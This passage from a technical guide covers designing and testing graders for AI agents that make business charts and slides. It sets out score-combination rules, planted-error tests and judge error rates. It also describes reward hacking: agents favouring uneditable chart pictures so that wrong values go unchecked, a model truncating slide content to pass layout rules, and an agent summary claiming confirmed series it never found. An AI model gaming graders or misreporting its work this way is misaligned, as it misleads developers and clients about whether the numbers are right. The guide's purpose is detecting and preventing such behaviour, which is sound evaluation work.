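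When a criterion stays unverified, the grader should report both possible scores. Suppose the revenue chart is a picture whose values nobody can read precisely, and everything else is right. The slide scores 0 if any column is wrong and 90 if every column is right. An average of 45 would be wrong in both cases. Ignoring the unverified criterion would give 90, which rewards an agent for making its numbers hard to check.

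### State how the scores are combined

The same marks can produce very different scores. Suppose an agent makes three charts that meet 10 of 10, 9 of 10 and 15 of 30 criteria:

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of charts that meet every criterion | 1 / 3 | 33% |
| Average of the charts' pass rates | (100% + 90% + 50%) / 3 | 80% |
| Share of all criteria met | 34 / 50 | 68% |

*SpreadsheetBench 2* shows how easily these rules get confused. It describes its visualization scores as average rubric pass rates, but they look like percentages of tasks passed. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 62.50, GPT-5.2 scores 45.83 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 41.67. There are 24 tasks, and all eight models' scores are multiples of 1/24 (Claude's is 15/24). Average pass rates would almost never all be multiples of 1/24, especially since one of Claude's charts met 3 of 23 criteria. A task may have counted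 as passed only if it met every criterion, but the paper doesn't describe such a rule.

A later breakdown gives Claude 76.2 overall, a weighted average of 72.7 for data and 82.0 for format, which implies a weight of about 62% on data. The agreement figures in the human audit imply that a similar share of the criteria concern data, so 76.2 is probably the share of all criteria met.

The comparison of judges may mix two of these rules. GLM-4.6V's scores are the same multiples of 1/24 as in the main results, but those from GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.7-plus are not. So some of the apparent gap between GLM-4.6V and the other two judges could come from how the scores were calculated. The human audit compares individual marks, so it doesn't have this problem.

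The rule also affects how readers interpret a score. A score of 62.5 could mean that 15 of 24 charts were ready to use, or that a typical chart failed more than a third of its criteria. A grader should publish the formula with the scores, along with a worked example showing how one chart's marks produce its final score.

### Don't choose weights to match quick preferences

Adjusting the weights until the scores agree with people's preferences can go wrong, as a study by Chen and colleagues shows. People ranked five decks by overall quality for each of 24 tasks. The full *PresentBench* score had an average rank correlation of 0.532 with their rankings, compared with 0.303 for an older method in which a model rates each deck from 1 to 5. People's agreement with each other was 0.664.

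When the researchers left out the check of each slide against the source documents, the correlation rose to 0.673. Anyone who tuned the rubric to match these rankings would therefore have removed the check most likely to catch a wrong number in a chart. People typically took about three minutes to rank five decks, and Chen and colleagues suggest that they had little time to look anything up, so they went by structure and layout.

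More time helps only partly, because even careful expert rankings of whole deliverables, like those in GDPval, can't show how much a wrong chart lowered a deliverable's rank.

The weights should instead reflect how serious each failure would be for the client. If the fourth column is wrong, somebody has to withdraw the slide and perhaps correct a decision the board has already made. A wrong title requires an embarrassing correction, and an uneditable chart adds half an hour of work next quarter. The client can usually rank these failures, even with no opinion on whether a zero baseline should be worth 25 points or 20.

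## Test the grader before relying on it

A grader with a sound rubric can still give wrong grades because its code skips a series or its VLM judge misreads an axis. The most direct test is to run the grader on charts with known faults. A *planted error* is a fault that someone adds to a correct deliverable to see whether the grader finds it.

### Plant one error at a time

The test has six steps:

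1. Collect deliverables whose charts a person has checked against the source, with a mix of chart types.
2. Copy each deliverable once for every kind of error, and plant one error in each copy.
3. Write down which criteria should now fail and which should still pass.
4. Open each copy and confirm that the error is there.
5. Add sound charts, including some that look suspicious.
6. Run the grader, then count misses and false alarms separately for each kind.

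For the revenue slide, the planted errors could be:

| Planted error | How to plant it | What the grader should report |
|---|---|---|
| Changed value | Set Q4 to 118 in the embedded workbook and the cached values | The Q4 column doesn't match the accounts |
| Short range | End the series at Q3 but leave Q4 in the table | Q4 has no column |
| Stale cache | Set only the cached Q4 value to 118 | The cache and the workbook differ |
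| Cut axis | Set the axis minimum to 100 | The columns don't start at zero |
| Swapped labels | Type "110" over the Q3 column and "107" over Q4 | Two labels don't match their columns |
| Wrong title | Change the growth rate to 16% | The title gives the wrong growth rate |
| Picture | Replace the native chart with an image of it | Nobody can edit the chart's data |

A few copies should also contain the same error in several places, such as a wrong value of 118 in the workbook, the chart and the title. A grader that checks only whether the parts of a deck match will pass these copies.

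*MAWILE* (2026) describes a toolkit for testing language-model graders. The toolkit uses a record like the one in step 3. Each type of alteration comes with a statement of where it applies, how the verdict should change and how to validate it.

Step 4 matters because a planted error doesn't always take effect. Kim and colleagues planted defects in public slide decks to train a model that spots visual defects, and kept a defect only if the rendered slide changed as they expected. For charts, the file needs checking too, because replacing a native chart with a picture of it should leave the slide looking the same.

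The sound charts in step 5 should have features that the grader might wrongly flag as errors. Good examples are a line chart axis that runs from 100 to 112, range bars that start at $15, a typed label that reads "110 (unaudited)", and values charted in $ million whose source cells are in dollars.

It also helps to vary the size of an error. On a 400-pixel picture of the revenue chart, measurement should catch a column drawn at 112 but could miss one at 111. *VLM-SlideEval* (Kang, Bao and Goswami, 2025) changed the position, wording and style of elements on 234 slides by increasing amounts and had five VLMs rate the results. For position and style, ratings on a 100-point scale tracked the severity of the damage no better than ratings on a 5-point scale, and they were less consistent. For position, the 100-point ratings got worse or stayed level on 62% to 73% of the increases in severity, compared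 with 87% to 95% for the 5-point ratings. Part of that gap arises because the measure counts an unchanged rating as consistent, and ratings stay unchanged more often on a coarse scale. The study didn't alter any chart data.

Somebody who hasn't read the rubric should choose some of the errors to plant in the test charts. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) reports that established rubrics could miss errors planted in medical answers, especially errors nobody could have anticipated. New criteria aimed at the missed errors caught some of them but also flagged the original answers. Anyone who adds a criterion after a miss should therefore rerun the grader on the sound charts too. Planted errors may differ from the ones agents make, so the test set should include real mistakes from past deliverables.

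### Read the results by kind

Here are made-up results for a grader tested on 40 charts of each kind:

| Version of the chart | Charts the grader failed (of 40) | Failed for the right reason |
|---|---|---|
| Changed value | 40 | 40 |
| Short range | 22 | 22 |
| Stale cache | 38 | 38 |
| Cut axis | 39 | 39 |
| Swapped labels | 31 | 24 |
| Wrong title | 36 | 36 |
| Picture | 40 | 40 |
| Sound and plain | 1 | – |
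| Sound but suspicious | 14 | – |

The grader failed 246 of the 280 faulty charts, or 88%, but it missed 18 of the 40 short ranges. Its code probably starts from the plotted points and never checks for source cells that weren't plotted, which is a fixable bug. It also failed seven of the charts with swapped labels for a reason other than the swap, so the agent would get the wrong feedback on those.

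Almost all the false alarms are on the suspicious charts. If most of these false alarms are on line charts, the grader is probably applying the zero-baseline rule to lines. A client whose decks are full of line charts would then get false alarms at a much higher rate than the average of 15 in 80. False alarms matter most with a good agent, because sound charts will greatly outnumber faulty ones.

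A grader that makes no mistakes on n independent charts could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. If it catches 40 changed values out of 40, it could still miss 7.5% of them in the long run, and getting that limit down to 1% takes about 300 charts without a mistake. Forty copies of one chart are much weaker evidence than 40 different charts.

Published figures for judges often leave out the number a client needs most, which is the share of faulty items the judge passes. *IChart2Code* (2026), a benchmark for interactive charts, compares a model's pass and fail marks with those of human annotators. It reports a precision of 0.858 and a recall of 0.913, treating a pass as the positive result. About 14% of the items the judge passed should therefore have failed, and the judge failed about 9% of the items that deserved a pass. The share of faulty items it passed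 also depends on how many items were faulty. That share would be about 15% if half of all items were sound, and about 60% if 80% were sound.

*ReDeck* (2026) has a better format for reporting how well a judge detects layout faults on slides. It gives *sensitivity*, the share of faulty slides the judge flags, and *specificity*, the share of sound slides it passes. Two raters from outside the research team labelled the slides and settled their disagreements before seeing the judge's answers, so those answers couldn't influence the labels.

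### How small error rates add up

In the human audit of *SpreadsheetBench 2*, the majority vote of three judges agreed with people on 94.5% of 806 criteria for 24 charts. That is about 34 criteria per chart. If mistakes were independent and people were always right, the share of charts graded without a single mistake would be

0.945^34 = 0.146

or about 15%. The same calculation for other cases gives:

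| Agreement per criterion | 8 criteria per chart | 34 criteria per chart |
|---|---|---|
| 94.5% | 64% | 15% |
| 99% | 92% | 71% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

The true share of the 24 charts that the judge grades without a mistake is probably higher than 15%, because mistakes tend to cluster on difficult charts. A judge that misreads one axis may get every bar on that chart wrong and make no mistakes on the next. If the judge errs on 1% of criteria for half the charts and 10% for the other half, its average error rate is still 5.5%, but it grades 71% of the easy charts and 3% of the difficult ones without a mistake, or 37% overall.

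Mistakes can also cluster on certain kinds of criteria, but this doesn't help in the same way, because every chart has some difficult criteria. If a judge is always right on 17 criteria and wrong 11% of the time on the other 17, it grades only about 14% of charts without a mistake. Mistakes are likely to cluster on vague criteria. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a manual audit of 600 of GPT-4o's decisions about written answers, in which most disagreements concerned qualities such as completeness and clarity, not facts. In *ChartJudgeBench* (2026), ten students' verdicts matched the benchmark's fixed criteria for 96% of reproduced charts, but for only 65% of comparisons of visual style.

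A grading mistake about a colour may lower a score by a few points, while one about a plotted value can fail a good chart or pass a bad one. A VLM judge marks only three of the eight criteria in the revenue slide's rubric. If the programs that check the rest made no mistakes and the judge was right 94.5% of the time, about 84% of slides would get a fully correct set of marks. An audit should report the share of fully correct slides directly, because the agreement rate alone doesn't show how the mistakes cluster.

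### When a right answer looks wrong

A grader can also fail correct work because it can't find the answer. In *Grading the Grader*, Zheng and Hsu (2026) measured how often this happened to LAMBDA, an AI system that analyses data. They gave it 153 questions, each with a data file and a single correct number. One person read every full transcript and judged that 72 of the answers matched the correct number.

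The automated graders got very different results from the same system:

| Grader | Right answers recognized (of 72) | LAMBDA's apparent score |
|---|---|---|
| Program that takes the last number in the output | 19 (26%) | 12% |
| Program that searches the passage closest to the question's wording | 62 (86%) | 41% |
| That program, with GPT-4o-mini rechecking its failures | 70 (97%) | 46% |
| Person | 72 | 47% |

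A developer using the first program would have thought LAMBDA was right 12% of the time, when the true figure was 47%. In one case, LAMBDA printed the correct probability, 0.61, but the second program picked out a 2 from the code that rounded the result. None of the graders passed a wrong answer, but the test had only 81 wrong answers, so the true rate of such passes could be as high as 3.7%.

Much of the improvement came from a follow-up request. When LAMBDA's output contained no clear number, or too many, the researchers' program asked it to reply with the number alone. Without that request, the grader that used GPT-4o-mini recognized only 35% of the right answers. The person could also work faster by judging excerpts of up to 100 characters, which gave the same result as the full review 89% of the time.

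The main lesson applies to charts too, because a grader that can't read a file may report that the chart's values are wrong when the only failure is its own. Asking the agent for a data file in a fixed format serves the same purpose as asking for the number alone. The accuracy figures don't apply to charts, because a chart has many values and each belongs to a particular label. The model's 3% tolerance is too loose for the revenue chart. The second program would miss two quarters with swapped values, because it compared the correct answer with the closest number it had found.

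Zheng and Hsu also note that their single annotator could see the automated grades while reading the excerpts, and that they tested only one AI system. A chart audit should use two annotators who don't know the grader's verdicts.

### What training against a grade can teach

Training can make an agent repeat errors that the grader misses. Suppose an agent makes eight versions of the revenue slide, all with a column wrongly drawn at 118. Seven use native charts and score 0. The eighth uses a picture and scores 90, because the grader counts values it can't read as correct. Training then makes the agent more likely to use pictures, even though the picture has the same error. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive.

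*Reward hacking* is when a model raises its score without doing better work. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report for a general-purpose language model, describes the model cutting off overlong content or distorting the spacing in slides to satisfy layout rules. The developers responded by measuring the rendered slide.

The evidence from charts comes mostly from *chart-to-code* training, in which a model writes code to reproduce a chart from an image. *Visual-ERM* (2026) reports that scores based on text or image similarity rose quickly and then levelled off while the charts did not improve, which it calls "consistent with reward hacking". One chart had an image similarity above 0.99 despite errors in its vertical axis and the position of its bubbles. The paper proposes a competing reward, so its authors had an interest in finding faults with the older ones, but the example still shows that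 a global similarity score can be high when an axis is wrong.

Training with a reward doesn't always go wrong. *ViCo* (2026) continued chart-to-code training for 2,000 steps, twice the usual length, with a reward based on a structured description of the chart. The reward and separate GPT-4o scores rose together, although the GPT-4o scores slipped from 3.6 to 3.5 after step 1,500. This is encouraging, but GPT-4o judged images and could have missed the same small errors in the data throughout.

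The form of the reward seems to matter. *Breaking the SFT Plateau* (2025) describes an early method in which a VLM scores each reproduced chart against the original on six aspects, including data. In *CharTide* (2026), a VLM judge used alone gave the worst results on most measures, and small factual questions about the chart worked better. Adding the judge to an image-similarity reward lowered the score for fine details only from 80.5 to 80.3, which is weak evidence against combining them. Rule-based scoring can also miss flaws. In *MM-ReCoder* (2026), a program gave full marks to a chart with overlapping text.

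All of these chart-to-code methods have a correct chart to compare with, which a grader of business decks usually lacks. Rewards for slides may not depend on the data at all. The reinforcement learning in *Building Presentation Intelligence for High-Quality Slide Generation* (2026) uses five layout measures, including white space, balance and readable fonts. A revenue column at 118 would score the same as one at 110 unless it disturbed the layout, so this stage of training does not reward the agent for getting the number right. *CogEvol* (2026) describes a slide reward that includes rules for chart geometry and a VLM's score for content. Its visual judges receive only the rendered output and records from automated tests, not the model's account of its work.

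The next table is inference from how such rewards work, since none of these studies measured these habits in business decks:

| Gap in the grader | What training could favour | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| It reads only the printed labels | Correct labels on wrong columns | Compare each column's height with its label |
| It checks values only in native charts | Pictures | Count unread values as unverified, and try another method |
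| It averages over the charts it finds | Fewer charts | Give each missing required chart a zero |

Developers can watch for these habits by counting the charts, pictures and typed labels in each batch of decks. They should also have people check a sample of charts against the source data, and they should keep those results out of the reward. If the reward keeps rising while the share of correct charts doesn't, developers should stop training until they have fixed the grader.

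### Revise the agent and the grader together

Gao and colleagues tested DUET, their system for alternately revising the instructions of an agent and its grader, on two sets of spreadsheet tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 served as both agent and grader. They scored the agent by its accuracy on SpreadsheetBench Verified, 400 expert-checked tasks from SpreadsheetBench, and by its win rate against human work on GDPval tasks that call for a workbook. They scored the grader by how often it rated the better of two workbooks higher, with half credit for a tie.

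| | SpreadsheetBench | GDPval workbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, before | 72.6% | 47.6% |
| Agent, after | 84.7% | 52.2% |
| Grader, before | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| Grader, after | 72.8% | 78.5% |

The better grader contributed little to the 12-point gain on SpreadsheetBench. Two methods that revised only the agent's instructions reached 81.6% and 82.8%, and the grader's own score barely changed. Grading improved most clearly on GDPval, where the researchers chose pairs in which the worse workbook looked more complete. This test is relevant to charts that look better than their data, but it had only 34 pairs, and the result varied considerably between runs.

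With GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent's accuracy on SpreadsheetBench barely changed, from 62.2% to 62.9%. The grader improved from 45% to 55%, but guessing would score about 50%. Gao and colleagues report no separate results for charts and used the benchmarks' own evaluators instead of human judgements.

DUET's grader instructions are still useful. They tell the grader to open the workbook, recalculate the important numbers and look at a screenshot of any chart. They also tell it to treat the agent's summary as a claim to check, which would have exposed the agent that reported four confirmed series after its search had found none. The SpreadsheetBench version has the grader work out the expected result before looking at the agent's output, and it's best to build reference values first in the same way.

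One GDPval grader judged a workbook excellent, but its reply was in the wrong format, so the system recorded a middling default score. A test with planted errors should count such replies separately, because a default score can be mistaken for the grader's own score.

A grader may need new work from the agent to keep improving. On a set of financial research questions, revising only the grader raised its score from 67.9% to 68.8%, while revising both the grader and the agent raised it to 75.0%. This is a good reason to add errors from the latest version of the agent to a chart grader's test set. The old planted errors should stay in the set to show whether a revision that fixes one kind of miss brings back another. Some charts should also stay hidden from whoever revises the grader, because otherwise the revised instructions may fit the test charts but fail on new ones.
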